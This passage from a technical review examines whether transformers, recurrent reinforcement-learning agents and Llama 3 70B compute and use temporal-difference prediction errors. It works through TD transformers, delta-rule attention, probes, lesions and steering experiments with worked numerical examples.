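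Patching from real inputs keeps each copied value realistic, especially if the two runs differ in little besides the error, but the combination of values can still be unnatural. In ordinary play z always equals r − V, so changing z while leaving the reward and old estimate alone creates a state the agent never enters by itself. Any experiment that isolates the error signal has to break this relationship, so no intervention can be both perfectly isolated and perfectly natural. The researcher can break it by small amounts and check whether units that are normally silent have switched on. Changing the payouts or the agent's earlier experience instead gives a comparison with no unnatural activations. If a natural error and an artificial one of the same size change the next estimate equally, a hidden pathway becomes a much less likely explanation.

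## Networks in which the error is used by construction

In a few networks, the equations show that a later computation uses a prediction error. These networks are known positive cases for checking probes, lesions and steering, and the three-number network is a known negative case.

### A transformer that does TD learning

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a transformer that estimates the value of a state from a record of transitions, while its weights stay fixed. It uses linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax step. Its input is a matrix Z with one column for each of n transitions and a last column for the query, the state whose value the network should estimate. Each state has a list of features φ, and φ′ stands for the features of the next state:

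| Row | Transition 1 | … | Transition n | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | φ₁ | … | φₙ | φ_q |
| Next state | γφ′₁ | … | γφ′ₙ | 0 |
| Bottom row | r₁ | … | rₙ | 0 |

Each layer applies the update

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

The fixed matrix M stops the other columns from reading the query. P is zero except for a 1 in its bottom-right corner, so only the bottom row of Z ever changes. Q compares the features of different columns. With the weights that Wang and colleagues chose, the bottom entry y of column j changes as follows:

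yⱼ ← yⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ · (γφ′ⱼ − φⱼ)

This computation is equivalent to TD learning. Let the estimated value of a state with features φ be w · φ, with w starting at zero, and let each layer add (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢφᵢ to w. The update then changes yⱼ by γ times the change in the next state's value, minus the change in the old state's value. Since yⱼ starts out as the reward, it always equals rⱼ + γw · φ′ⱼ − w · φⱼ, the TD error of that transition. The next layer multiplies each transition's features by that transition's error to correct the values.

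The network doesn't store w anywhere. Its answer appears in the query column, which has the form of a transition with no reward and no next state. The bottom entry of that column is 0 + 0 − V, so the network's output is that entry with the sign reversed.

Suppose the record contains two transitions, from A to B with a reward of 0 and from B to the end with a reward of 1. A has the features (1, 0), B has (0, 1) and the end has (0, 0). With γ at 0.9 and two transitions, the step size is 1/2:

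| After layer | Error for A→B | Error for B→end | V(A) | V(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.75 |

The first layer changes only V(B), because only the transition from B has an error. B's new value of 0.5 then makes the move from A better than expected by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the second layer raises V(A) by half of that. With more layers, the estimates approach the true values, 0.9 for A and 1 for B.

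If a researcher sets A's error to 0 after the first layer, the second layer leaves V(A) at 0 instead of raising it to 0.225. Setting the error to 0.9 raises V(A) to 0.45, and setting it to −0.45 lowers V(A) to −0.225. V(B) is 0.75 in every case. The signal therefore passes the tests for use as error, because its effect is specific to one state, has the right sign and is proportional to the error.

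The lesion also affects every later layer, because each layer adds to the bottom row instead of recalculating it, so the missing 0.45 is never restored. After the second layer, the entry for A is 0.225, although the true error for the current estimates is 0.675. From then on, the lesion is equivalent to lowering the reward for leaving A by 0.45, and V(A) eventually settles at 0.45 instead of 0.9. To change the error for one layer only, the researcher would have to add the 0.45 back afterwards.

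Probing also gives different results here than in the three-number network, where δ was decodable because its parts were. In the input, the bottom row is both the reward and the error, because all values start at zero, so a probe can't separate the two. From the first layer on, the row holds only the error. A linear probe fitted across many tasks could then read δ exactly from a transition's column, but not r, V or V′, because w differs from task to task.

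### Trained weights

A hand-built network shows only what a transformer can do, so Wang and colleagues trained a three-layer network from random weights to see what training produces. They used 4,000 randomly generated tasks, each a chain of ten states in which most states led to one of the next two. The layers shared the same P and Q, and training could change every entry of both. Training pushed the network only toward accurate value estimates, without specifying how to reach them. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained matrices closely matched the hand-built ones up to a scaling factor, which amounts to a different learning rate.

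TD learning did not emerge when the transition probabilities or the features were the same in every task. A one-layer network learned weights that make no use of the next state. Its output still matches one step of TD learning, because the error is just the reward when all values are zero. Results from a one-layer network therefore can't establish that a network uses a comparison.

When each of the three layers had its own weights, the first layer came close to the hand-built pattern, but the part that reads the next state became weaker in deeper layers. The weakening in the last layer doesn't affect the output, because the query has no next state. The network's estimates still closely resembled those of TD learning. The shared-weight network is stronger evidence because its weights match as well as its outputs.

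In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) tested whether the network had simply copied the TD rule that trained it. They also trained 30-layer networks with Monte Carlo targets, which are the discounted rewards the agent actually goes on to collect, and these networks ended up with the same TD weights. The paper also proves that these weights minimize the training objective as the number of layers goes to infinity. Other weights might minimize it too, and the paper doesn't prove that training always finds the TD weights.

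These networks receive neatly arranged transitions and train only on value estimation, so results from them do not show whether ordinary pretrained language models also learn by TD in context.

### Softmax attention and chain of thought

Two papers from 2026 extend the construction, and both change where the error appears in the network. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the softmax attention of ordinary transformers. Its network keeps r, γV′ and V in three separate rows. An attention head combines them with weights of 1, 1 and −1, so the TD error exists only inside the head, before it is used to update the values.

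A probe would decode δ from these three rows just as it does in the three-number network, but here the later weights read all three rows. Deleting the error from the rows by projection would be a poor test, because the projection itself makes part of the correction that the lesion is supposed to prevent. For example, if r is 1, γV′ is 0.45 and V is 0.8, then δ is 0.65, and the projection lowers r and γV′ by about 0.22 each and raises V by the same amount. Zeroing what the head computes from the rows avoids this problem.

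The evidence from training is weaker than for linear attention. The trained weights had the expected signs, but the researchers prevented training from overwriting features or rewards, and they showed the weights from the point in training when they most resembled the construction. Their proof that the estimates converge also requires a strong condition. With γ at 0.9, each state must place more than 95% of its attention on transitions that start from that same state.

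In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) run a single layer of linear attention repeatedly. Each run generates a new column containing the next version of w, so the "chain of thought" consists of lists of numbers instead of words. Here the TD error is an attention score, which sets how much the newest column takes from an earlier one. The score between a transition and the current w is r + γw · φ′ − w · φ, and the layer adds the transition's features to w in proportion to it.

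| Network | Where the TD error is | Probe on a single column |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | bottom row of the transition's column | finds it |
| Softmax attention | inside the attention head | finds it, by combining its parts |
| Chain of thought | attention score between two columns | misses it |

In the chain-of-thought network, the transition's column lacks w and the newest column lacks the transition, so a probe on either column fails to find the error, even though the error drives all the learning. A researcher would have to record the attention scores to find it. Training also produced this pattern in ten runs with every weight free to change, so a network can learn to use an error that the usual probes would miss.

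### Delta-rule attention

Some language models have an error-correcting rule built into their layers. Ordinary attention uses all earlier tokens, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Linear-attention models instead compress those tokens into a memory, a matrix S of fixed size. For each token, a layer computes a key k, which serves as an address, and a value v, the content to store there. "Value" here is unrelated to future reward. Multiplying S by k retrieves the content stored at that address.

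The simplest version adds each new pair to the memory:

S ← S + vkᵀ

If the memory returns 5 for a key of length 1 and the new content is 7, it will afterwards return 12. The delta rule subtracts the old content first:

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

With β at 0.25, the memory now returns 5 + 0.25 × (7 − 5) = 5.5, the same result as when the lever agent corrects its estimate. A β of 1 would replace the old content, and a β of 0 would leave it unchanged. The content at other keys changes in proportion to their overlap with k, so at a key with an overlap of 0.6 it rises by 0.3.

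*KDA+* (2026) traces this rule in linear attention to work by Schlag and colleagues in 2021. *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) calls v − Sk the "value-prediction error" and shows that the update is one step of gradient descent on half its squared length. The simple additive rule also follows a gradient, but *FG²-GDN* (2026) explains that its objective only measures how well the retrieved content correlates with v. The additive rule does not subtract the retrieved content from v, so its update does not fall to zero when the two match.

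Software need not compute the difference v − Sk separately, since it can get the same result by erasing a fraction β of the old content and writing a fraction β of the new. However, the version that *A Persistent-State Dataflow Accelerator for Memory-Bound Linear Attention Decode on FPGA* (2026) implements on a chip retrieves the old content, subtracts it and writes the correction in three explicit steps.

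*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) compares several designs of this kind. Mamba-2 and Mamba-3 let old content fade but don't subtract it before writing. DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention do subtract it, and the last two also let the memory fade. The paper's new design controls erasing and writing separately, so the update is no longer always an error. Suppose the memory already returns 7 and the new content is 7. If the layer erases half of the old content and writes all of the new, the memory returns 10.5, although there was nothing to correct. This violates Caplin and Dean's condition of no surprise equivalence. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters, the new design had the best overall results in the paper's tests, so strict error correction is evidently not necessary for a useful memory.

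### Language models that contain it

Some large released models already use delta-rule layers. Moonshot built its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 on Kimi Delta Attention, according to its announcement, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (Kimi, 2026). In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 such layers among the model's 93. The other 24 use forms of attention that look up earlier tokens directly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November 2026, has the same 69 layers, and GLM-5.3-Flash also mixes Kimi Delta Attention with other kinds of attention.

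Because the weights of both Kimi models are public, researchers can intervene on the error. Setting β to 0 at one token is a crude intervention because it stops the layer from storing anything about that token. Replacing v − Sk with v removes only the comparison. In the example above, the memory would then return 5 + 0.25 × 7 = 6.75 instead of 5.5. If later predictions get worse, the model may depend on the subtraction as well as the storage. They could also get worse because the memory holds unusually large numbers, so researchers would again need a control with equal changes in other directions.

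### Memories with a surprise term

Some designers call the gradient that updates a memory its "surprise". *Nested Learning* (2025) even describes the ordinary training of a linear layer by backpropagation as a surprise-based memory. Google's Titans architecture has an explicit surprise term U, which carries over from one token to the next. For a memory that is a single matrix, and leaving out forgetting, the rule is

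U ← ηU + θ(v − Sk)kᵀ

S ← S + U

Suppose θ is 0.25, η is 0.5 and the error is again 2. The stored content rises from 5 to 5.5 at once, then to 5.75 and 5.875 over the next two tokens if their keys don't overlap with the first, and approaches 6. A researcher who measured immediately would therefore see only half the effect of steering.

The memory error differs from surprisal because neither the surprise term nor the delta rule takes the token's probability as an input. If nothing is stored at a key, Sk is 0 and the error is the whole of v, even if the model was almost certain which token would come next. A token that had a probability of 1 in 1,000 produces no error if the memory already returns its v. Memory error and surprisal may still correlate in ordinary text, so a probe for surprisal could succeed by detecting the memory error.

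### Error about the world or about a stored association

In the TD transformer, the rewards and transitions come from outside the network, so the error concerns a task in the world, even though it includes the network's own estimate of the next value. In a delta-rule layer, the model computes both the key k and the value v (the "outcome") from its own activations at the same token, so the error v − Sk measures the gap between what the memory holds for that key and what the layer is about to store.

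Such a gap can still be about the world, depending on what the keys and values encode. Suppose a text reports that the left lever paid 7. By the time the model processes the "7", earlier layers may have added information about the left lever to that token's stream. If k encodes the lever and v encodes the payout, then v − Sk is the difference between the new payout and the remembered one. But if k encodes the digit and v encodes its position in the sentence, v − Sk is only an error about where the digit appears in the text. The memory uses the error by construction, but only experiments on the trained model can show what the error is about.

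A result from related networks is a reason for caution. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) studied models whose memory is a small network that gradient descent updates as the model processes its input. They retrained these models from scratch with the sign of every memory update reversed, so that each update made the memory fit its targets worse. A language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 16.43 to 16.19, and an image classifier's accuracy rose from 79.3% to 79.6%. Training can compensate for the reversed sign by learning values with the opposite sign. In models trained normally, taking more update steps per token improved the memory's fit but made performance worse. Liu and colleagues conclude that the memory mixes information from earlier tokens and does not store and retrieve associations.

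That compensation wouldn't fully work for the delta rule. The language model in this experiment had a memory objective that rewards correlation with v, like the additive rule, so its gradient doesn't subtract the retrieved content. In a delta-rule layer, reversing the update and the sign of v gives

S ← S + β(v + Sk)kᵀ

The new content now goes in with the right sign, but each write multiplies the old content by 1 + β instead of 1 − β, so it grows instead of shrinking. With β at 0.25, ten writes to the same key would multiply the original content by about 9. Networks might adapt to this in some other way, but the experiment didn't test that.

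Retraining also can't show whether a normally trained model depends on the direction of its updates. Reversing the update at a single token of a trained Kimi model would test this directly. If the layer stores payouts, reversing the update after a payout of 7 appears in the text should lower the stored payout from 5 to 4.5, and the model's later predictions should also fall.

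## Evidence from deep reinforcement-learning agents

Very few experiments on deep reinforcement-learning agents test whether a TD error represented in the activations has any effect. The closest experiment changes an error that outside software calculates and feeds to the network as an input. Other studies test decoded values, decoded plans, and errors in predicting images instead of rewards.

### Recurrent agents that learn with fixed weights

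The lever agent has real counterparts. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained recurrent networks on long series of related tasks. Most of the networks had 48 LSTM (long short-term memory) units, each of which holds a number and has learned gates that control what it stores, forgets and passes on. At each step, the network received the current observation, its last action and the last reward, and produced action probabilities and a value estimate. The researchers set the weights with an actor-critic algorithm, then froze them for testing.

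In one task, the network chose between two arms whose chances of giving a reward changed from one episode to the next. With its weights frozen, it tried both arms and settled on the better one about as efficiently as standard algorithms for this problem, so the learning must have happened in its activations. This learning was also much faster than training. In another task, the learning rates that Wang and colleagues estimated from the network's choices were orders of magnitude higher than the rate of 0.00005 used to train it.

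To see what the units encoded, Wang and colleagues correlated their activity with the last action, the last reward, the combination of the two, and the value of a choice. They found correlations with all four but did not look for a prediction error.

The researchers calculated the paper's prediction errors themselves, computing r + γV′ − V from the network's value output. This is the explicit error in Rojas and Lee's terms. In one two-step task, the first choice, A or B, led to its usual screen 80% of the time and to the other screen 20% of the time. One screen gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and these odds occasionally swapped. Suppose A leads to B's usual screen, which then gives a reward. A learner that only links choices to rewards will favor A next time, while one that takes the task's structure into account will favor B.

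The errors calculated from the network's output closely matched those of an algorithm that uses the task's structure (R² of 0.89). The simpler algorithm's errors explained almost nothing beyond that (R² below 0.000001). This shows that the network's value output reflects the task's structure, but not that any unit compares a reward with an expectation, because the researchers did the subtraction themselves. A linear probe might well have recovered the error from the units too, if they also carried the previous value estimate.

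Wang and colleagues did intervene on units in one case, but they were studying the learning rate, not the error signal. When the odds in a task changed often, the network learned faster, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the odds were. Lowering the output of the two units that tracked this most closely slowed the network's learning, so these units may help to set the learning rate. However, the reported comparison is only with the unaltered network, and lowering the output of two other equally active units might have had a similar effect.

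### Changing the error that an agent receives

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing an error signal. They split the agent into two recurrent networks, a critic and an actor. The critic received the reward and estimated value. Software calculated the prediction error from the critic's estimate and passed it to the actor, which chose the actions and never received the reward. This version behaved much like the original on the earlier tasks.

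The test copied an experiment on rats in which researchers blocked or triggered dopamine release. A safe arm always paid 1, and a risky arm paid 4 with a probability of either 12.5% or 50%. In each episode, the agent first had to pull each arm five times and then made 20 free choices. With all weights fixed, Wang and colleagues changed the error on its way to the actor:

| Event | Change to the error | Equivalent payout | Preference for the risky arm |
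|---|---|---|---|
| Risky arm pays 4 | −4 | 0 | falls |
| Safe arm pays 1 | −1 | 0 | rises |
| Risky arm pays nothing | +1 | 1 | rises |

The agent's preferences shifted in the same directions as the rats' had. The actor therefore uses the error, and changing the error shifts later choices in the direction expected of an error signal. Because the weights were fixed, the effect must have passed through the actor's activations.

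The experiment used only one size of change for each event, so it did not test whether the actor responds in proportion to the change. A second size would be easy to add. When the risky arm pays 12.5% of the time, its average payout is 0.5. Adding 1 to the error after every failure is like raising that average to about 1.38, which is more than the safe arm pays. Adding 0.25 would raise it to only about 0.72, so an actor that responds in proportion should still prefer the safe arm.

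The results also don't show what the actor does with the error. It could use the error to correct its stored preferences directly, or it could add back the expected value to recover the payout and learn from that. Wang and colleagues describe the signal as a way of giving the actor information about recent rewards, and suggest that any signal closely correlated with reward would work. The actor probably doesn't treat the error itself as a payout. An agent that keeps choosing the safe arm soon predicts its payout, so the error falls to about zero, and an actor that treated the error as a payout would wrongly value the arm at about zero. Telling the other two possibilities apart requires examining the actor's activations, and this experiment measured only choices.

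### Learning without an error signal

An agent can also learn within an episode without computing an error. In *What Is Going On Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?*, Alver and Precup (2021) propose that the activations of such agents hold a belief state, meaning a probability for each task the agent might be facing.

Suppose a bandit arm pays 1 on either 75% or 25% of pulls, and both rates are equally likely at first. After one win, the 75% rate is three times as likely as the 25% rate, and after a second win it is nine times as likely. The expected payout rises from 0.5 to 0.625 and then to 0.7. These updates fit the error-correction rule V + αδ, where V is the expected payout, with errors (δ) of 0.5 and 0.375 and learning rates (α) of 0.25 and 0.2. But an agent can get the same expected payouts by counting wins and losses, so fitting this rule is not enough to show that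 δ exists anywhere in the network.

Alver and Precup tested their proposal by training a second kind of agent. Its memory was reset after each episode, but it was given the task's identity from the second episode on. If the ordinary agent carries only a belief about the task from one episode to the next, the two kinds should perform alike. They did so in 20 training runs on each of two simple environments. In one environment, one of two arms always gave a reward of 1, and each agent had ten pulls. Both kinds of agent averaged a total reward of 9.5.

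This result fits both a belief and a corrected estimate. The first pull reveals which arm pays, so any agent that guesses once and then chooses correctly will average 9.5. An agent that corrected its value estimates by the full error, and used the fact that only one arm pays, would get the same score. Alver and Precup neither probed for an error nor intervened on the activations, so their experiment supports the belief account without excluding an error signal.

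### Decodable value in a maze-solving transformer

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) gives the clearest example of value that a probe can decode but the agent apparently doesn't use. Fang and Rajan trained three-layer transformers to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes. The input was a record of earlier exploration, with one memory token for each transition (the old state, the action, the new state and the reward), followed by a query token that gave the agent's current state. The network had to output the best action. The training program compared this output with the correct action, so it never computed a TD error.

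One kind of maze was a grid of 25 squares, and the other was a branching tree with up to 127 positions and a reward at the end of one branch. Each new maze used new codes for its positions, so the network had to work out the layout from the record. In the grids, it performed almost as well as possible after a single encounter with the reward. In over 60% of tests, compared with 2% by chance, it also took shortcuts through squares missing from the record.

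Fang and Rajan then fitted linear decoders to the query token and tested them on other mazes. The true value of a position is γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the reward. In the grids, where γ was 0.8, the decoder for this value had an average error of only 0.04 in the last layer. But another decoder predicted a false value, calculated from the straight-line distance to the reward, even more accurately. If the reward is three squares across and four up, the agent needs seven moves because it can't move diagonally, so the true value is about 0.21. The straight-line distance is five, so the false value is about 0.33.

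The better fit for straight-line distance suggests that the value decoder was using a map. Other decoders recovered the agent's position and the direction of the reward by the second layer. Fang and Rajan propose that the network finds this direction and chooses a move roughly that way, without comparing the values of different squares.

In the tree mazes, decoded value was reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, although two positions can be 12 steps apart. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, the decoder's R² was at most 0.53. The decoder did better with γ at 0.4, but the true value is then only 0.064 three steps from the reward and almost zero beyond that, so it could hardly guide the agent across the maze.

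The evidence that the network doesn't use value is indirect. Fang and Rajan did not delete the decoded value and check whether the agent's choices got worse. The limited range of value in the trees could also be due to the number of layers. In the transformer built to do TD learning, each layer carries value one step further back from the reward, so a three-layer version would also have values only within about three steps. This layer limit couldn't explain how the agent acts correctly from further away, but the short range alone doesn't rule out some TD-like computation near the reward.

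### What the attention ablations rule out

Fang and Rajan intervened on attention by blocking the query token, in one layer at a time, from attending to any memory token that involved a chosen position in the maze. They then measured the change in the network's loss, which is the surprisal of the correct action.

Hiding the positions between the agent and the reward made almost no difference to performance in either kind of maze. In the grids, only hiding positions near the agent or the reward in the second layer hurt performance. This is evidence against a planner that looks up each step of the route when it has to choose.

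In the trees, the researchers also let the last layer's query token attend only to memory tokens that involved its own position, and the output barely changed. Those tokens already carried the results of earlier computation. Decoders could predict from a memory token whether its transition lay on the path between the root and the reward. When the query token could attend only to tokens off this path, the agent's choices got worse.

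These ablations don't rule out an error signal. They block what the query token reads from memory, but memory tokens can still read one another. An error that corrected stored values would probably act between memory tokens, as it does in the TD transformer. In Fang and Rajan's account of the trees, information about the path also spreads between memory tokens. It could spread by linking neighboring transitions, without comparing predicted and actual value, but they did not probe for a TD error.

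The agent's behavior limits where such an error could act. In the grids, the agent did equally well from squares it had visited only before finding the reward and from squares it had visited only afterwards. A memory token can't use information from later tokens, so a reward can't change what the network stored earlier. Fang and Rajan infer that the network probably doesn't rely only on rewards changing how it processes later memories. But the query token comes last, so it can combine information from before and after the reward.

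When a network has spare capacity, an ablation that has no effect is also weaker evidence that the network doesn't use a signal. In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) set blocks of units to zero in agents trained on three control tasks. They were not looking for an error signal. Zeroing any block containing 30% of the first layer's units had no effect on an agent that balanced a pole on a cart. In the other two tasks, some ablations improved the score.

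### A Sokoban agent whose plans can be steered

Decoded plans have passed a stronger test than decoded values. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The agent is a three-layer recurrent network, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the grid. It has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game's rules.

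Bush and colleagues fitted linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe read only the network's 32 numbers for that square. Baseline probes of the same kind, fitted to the raw picture of the puzzle, did far worse. Letting the probes also read neighboring squares helped the baseline considerably but hardly improved the probes on the network. The network had therefore already combined information from around the grid.

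They then tested whether these plans affect what the agent does. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to a square at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the puzzle by the long route. As a control, they added random directions of similar size. The table shows average success rates over five trained probes and five random ones:

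| Layer | Agent's route, probe | Agent's route, random | Box's route, probe | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

General damage is an unlikely explanation, because a damaged agent would often fail the puzzle instead of solving it by a longer route that the researchers had chosen in advance. In the examples they show, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the new route. However, large changes can easily succeed by accident. Random directions worked about 30% of the time in most conditions, and the standard deviation of their success rates across random probes was as high as 38 percentage points. The 200 puzzles of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 designs.

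This experiment shows that the network uses the plans decoded from it, but a plan is not an error signal. The agent sometimes starts to plan a route for a box, then replaces it with a longer one when the first is blocked. Some part of the network may be comparing the plan with its likely result, and that part would be a good place to look for an error signal. Bush and colleagues did not probe for such a comparison, and the evidence so far that the agent evaluates plans is mainly examples like this. A test of an error signal would have to measure both which route the agent takes now and how it revises its next plan.

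### An agent that receives its own prediction error

In *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning with Predictive Processing Proximal Policy Optimization*, Küçükoğlu, Borkent and colleagues (2022) built a prediction error into an agent called P4O. The error concerns images, not rewards. One part of the network turns each Atari screen into a list of 512 numbers, x, and a recurrent part predicts that list in advance. The agent subtracts x from the prediction p, and the recurrent part receives only the difference:

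e = p − x

The training program also adds the squared prediction error to the loss it minimizes. After training for the same number of game steps, P4O scored significantly higher in four of six games than a similar agent without prediction. In Seaquest, P4O averaged 6,238 points and the other agent averaged 2,070.

To find out which change helped, Küçükoğlu and colleagues trained several variants on two of the hardest games. One variant received x itself instead of the error, but still learned to predict x through an extra output. Its scores did not differ significantly from P4O's (p > 0.05, N = 16, eight runs each). Another variant still received the error but was not trained to reduce it, and did significantly worse. So most of the benefit seems to come from learning to predict, not from receiving the error.

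The comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit. With eight runs of each agent, a one-tailed test has at least an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. Küçükoğlu and colleagues still recommend combining the error input with the prediction training, partly because the combination makes the network's inputs less correlated. But they measured those correlations in Seaquest runs that shared a single random seed, and the comparison of scores gives little reason to think that the lower correlation matters.

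More importantly, this comparison retrained the agent instead of lesioning a trained one, so it doesn't show that a trained P4O agent ignores the error. A trained agent has to use e, because its recurrent part gets no other information about what is on the screen. Setting e to zero would make every screen appear to match the prediction exactly, so the agent would be acting on its predictions alone. Its score would almost certainly collapse, but this would show only that the agent needs information about the screen.

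A better test would separate the error from the image. If the prediction p is 0.6 and the image value x is 0.5, the error e = p − x is 0.1, and it is also 0.1 if p is 0.9 and x is 0.8. A part of the network that responds only to the error should respond the same way in both cases, while a part that subtracts the error from the prediction to recover the image should respond differently. A researcher could then change e by small amounts and check whether the next prediction shifts in proportion. A proportional shift would still need careful interpretation, because correcting the prediction by the full error is the same calculation as recovering the image, p − e = x.

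## Temporal-difference errors in language models

Two research groups have reported TD errors in the activations of language models. One group also removed the candidate signal and measured the effect, a test that the studies of game-playing agents did not include.

### Llama and the two-step game

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), Demircan, Saanum and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model trained to predict text rather than collect rewards. They described simple tasks in its prompt and kept its weights fixed, so it could only learn in context.

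In the first task, Llama makes two choices in each episode. It first picks Left or Right, which leads to an apple or an orange but earns no points. It then picks Left or Right again and receives points. The same choices always have the same results. Llama played 100 games of 30 episodes, with random choices in the first seven episodes of each game. It earned significantly more points than chance and often found the best sequence, while the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as guessing.

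The first choice earns no points, so a "myopic" model that learns only from immediate reward would never learn to prefer one side. A Q-learning model, which passes value back from the second choice to the first, described Llama's choices better. Its negative log-likelihood was 2,729, compared with 2,864 for the myopic model (lower is better). Over the 4,600 choices that Llama made itself, a score of 2,729 is equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of about 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of this poor fit is unavoidable because the researchers sampled each choice at random from Llama's output probabilities, but Q-learning still describes Llama's behavior only loosely.

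Demircan and colleagues then searched the residual stream for a TD error. The stream has 8,192 numbers per token, and each can help to encode several things at once. To separate them, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations h as a sum of a few learned components, called latents. Its encoder computes a list of latents, u, and sets any negative ones to zero. Its decoder uses them to build a reconstruction h̃. Training minimizes

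‖h − h̃‖² + β‖u‖₁²

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes large latents, which pushes most of them to zero. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each task and each of Llama's 80 blocks (layers). They recorded activations at the word "pick", just before Llama outputs its choice, and correlated each latent with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model.

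The best match was a latent in block 34 with a correlation of 0.58, so it shares about a third of the error's variance. The researchers call such latents TD latents. In one variant of the game, the rewards changed partway through, and in another, the results of the first choice changed. In the examples they show, the latent jumped along with the error in both variants, including when Llama reached an unexpected fruit, which earns no points. A latent that stored only the reward would not do this, although one that tracked surprise might.

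### Removing the TD latent

To test whether the TD latent affects Llama's choices, Demircan and colleagues set it to 0 in the SAE's reconstruction of block 34's activations, then replaced the activations with that reconstruction before each choice. Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices fit Q-learning less well. As a control, they zeroed the block 34 latent that had the lowest correlation with the TD error, and the choices did not fit Q-learning any worse.

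The lesion therefore had some effect, which is the second of the four grades of use. The control is too weak to show a specific effect, because a latent with almost no correlation to the error might also be almost inactive, and zeroing it would then change almost nothing. A better control would be a latent as active as the lesioned one, or one of the latents that follow reward or Q-values, which the researchers had also found in Llama.

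Another problem is that the lesion acts at the word "pick", when Llama is about to choose, whereas an error signal should act when the outcome arrives. The lesion could therefore have interfered with how Llama uses what it had already learned, rather than with learning itself. To test learning, a researcher would have to lesion the signal at the token that gives the points and leave the "pick" tokens alone.

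It is also unclear what a 0 means for this latent. Because a TD error can be negative and a latent can't, a latent that follows the full range of the error must be above zero when the error is zero. If the latent equals 3 + δ, for example, its neutral value is 3, and setting it to 0 inserts an error of −3, which signals an outcome much worse than expected. If Llama uses the latent as an error, the lesion should make it avoid whatever it has just chosen. The researchers could check this in the choice data they already have.

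The labels raise further doubts because they come from the fitted Q-learning model rather than from Llama's own estimates. In an earlier version of the paper, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) explain that each label in this task averages the errors on the last four transitions. They chose four partly because it fit Llama's activations well, so the labels were not independent of the activations they were meant to explain. An average also can't correct individual estimates. If Left at the apple turns out 2 points better than expected and Right at the orange 2 points worse, the errors average to 0, although both estimates need to change. Llama's probabilities for Left and Right would be a better starting point for labels, since they show how strongly it favors one option over the other.

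Demircan and colleagues also scaled the TD latent by −10, and the best correlations with both Q-values and TD errors fell substantially in later blocks. The 2024 version describes this intervention as clamping, which is a different experiment. Scaling turns latent values of 0.5 and 0.7 into −5 and −7, which reverses the sign but keeps the information, whereas clamping would set both to −10 and erase it. Either intervention gives the latent negative values that the SAE's encoder can never produce, so the correlations may have dropped because of general damage.

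*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review of evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, proposes a "reward learning test" that would suit this latent. The researcher steers the model after each action, without any text about rewards, and checks whether its later choices change. If the researcher raised the latent after a particular action, and Llama came to prefer that action even after the steering stopped, that would be much better evidence that Llama uses the latent as an error signal than a drop in points.

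### Predicting another learner's moves

In the second task, Llama observed other agents instead of playing. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 Q-learning agents to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid, with a reward of +1 for reaching it and −1 for every other move. Llama read a record of an agent's moves and rewards and had to predict each next move.

Llama's predictions improved as the record grew. They were worse when the researchers replaced the rewards with random ones and left the moves unchanged, so Llama was not just copying patterns in the moves. Deleting the rewards made little difference while the agents were exploring, but it made Llama's predictions worse later.

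The labels in this task come from the Q-learning agents whose moves Llama was given. This avoids fitting a model to Llama's behavior, but the errors are then the agent's, not Llama's. Llama might represent them because an agent is likely to change its route after an outcome worse than it had estimated. A latent that tracks these errors could help Llama predict the agent without correcting any of Llama's own estimates. The two kinds of error can differ when an agent makes a random exploratory move. Llama may have predicted a different move, but the agent's TD error is zero if its value estimates are accurate.

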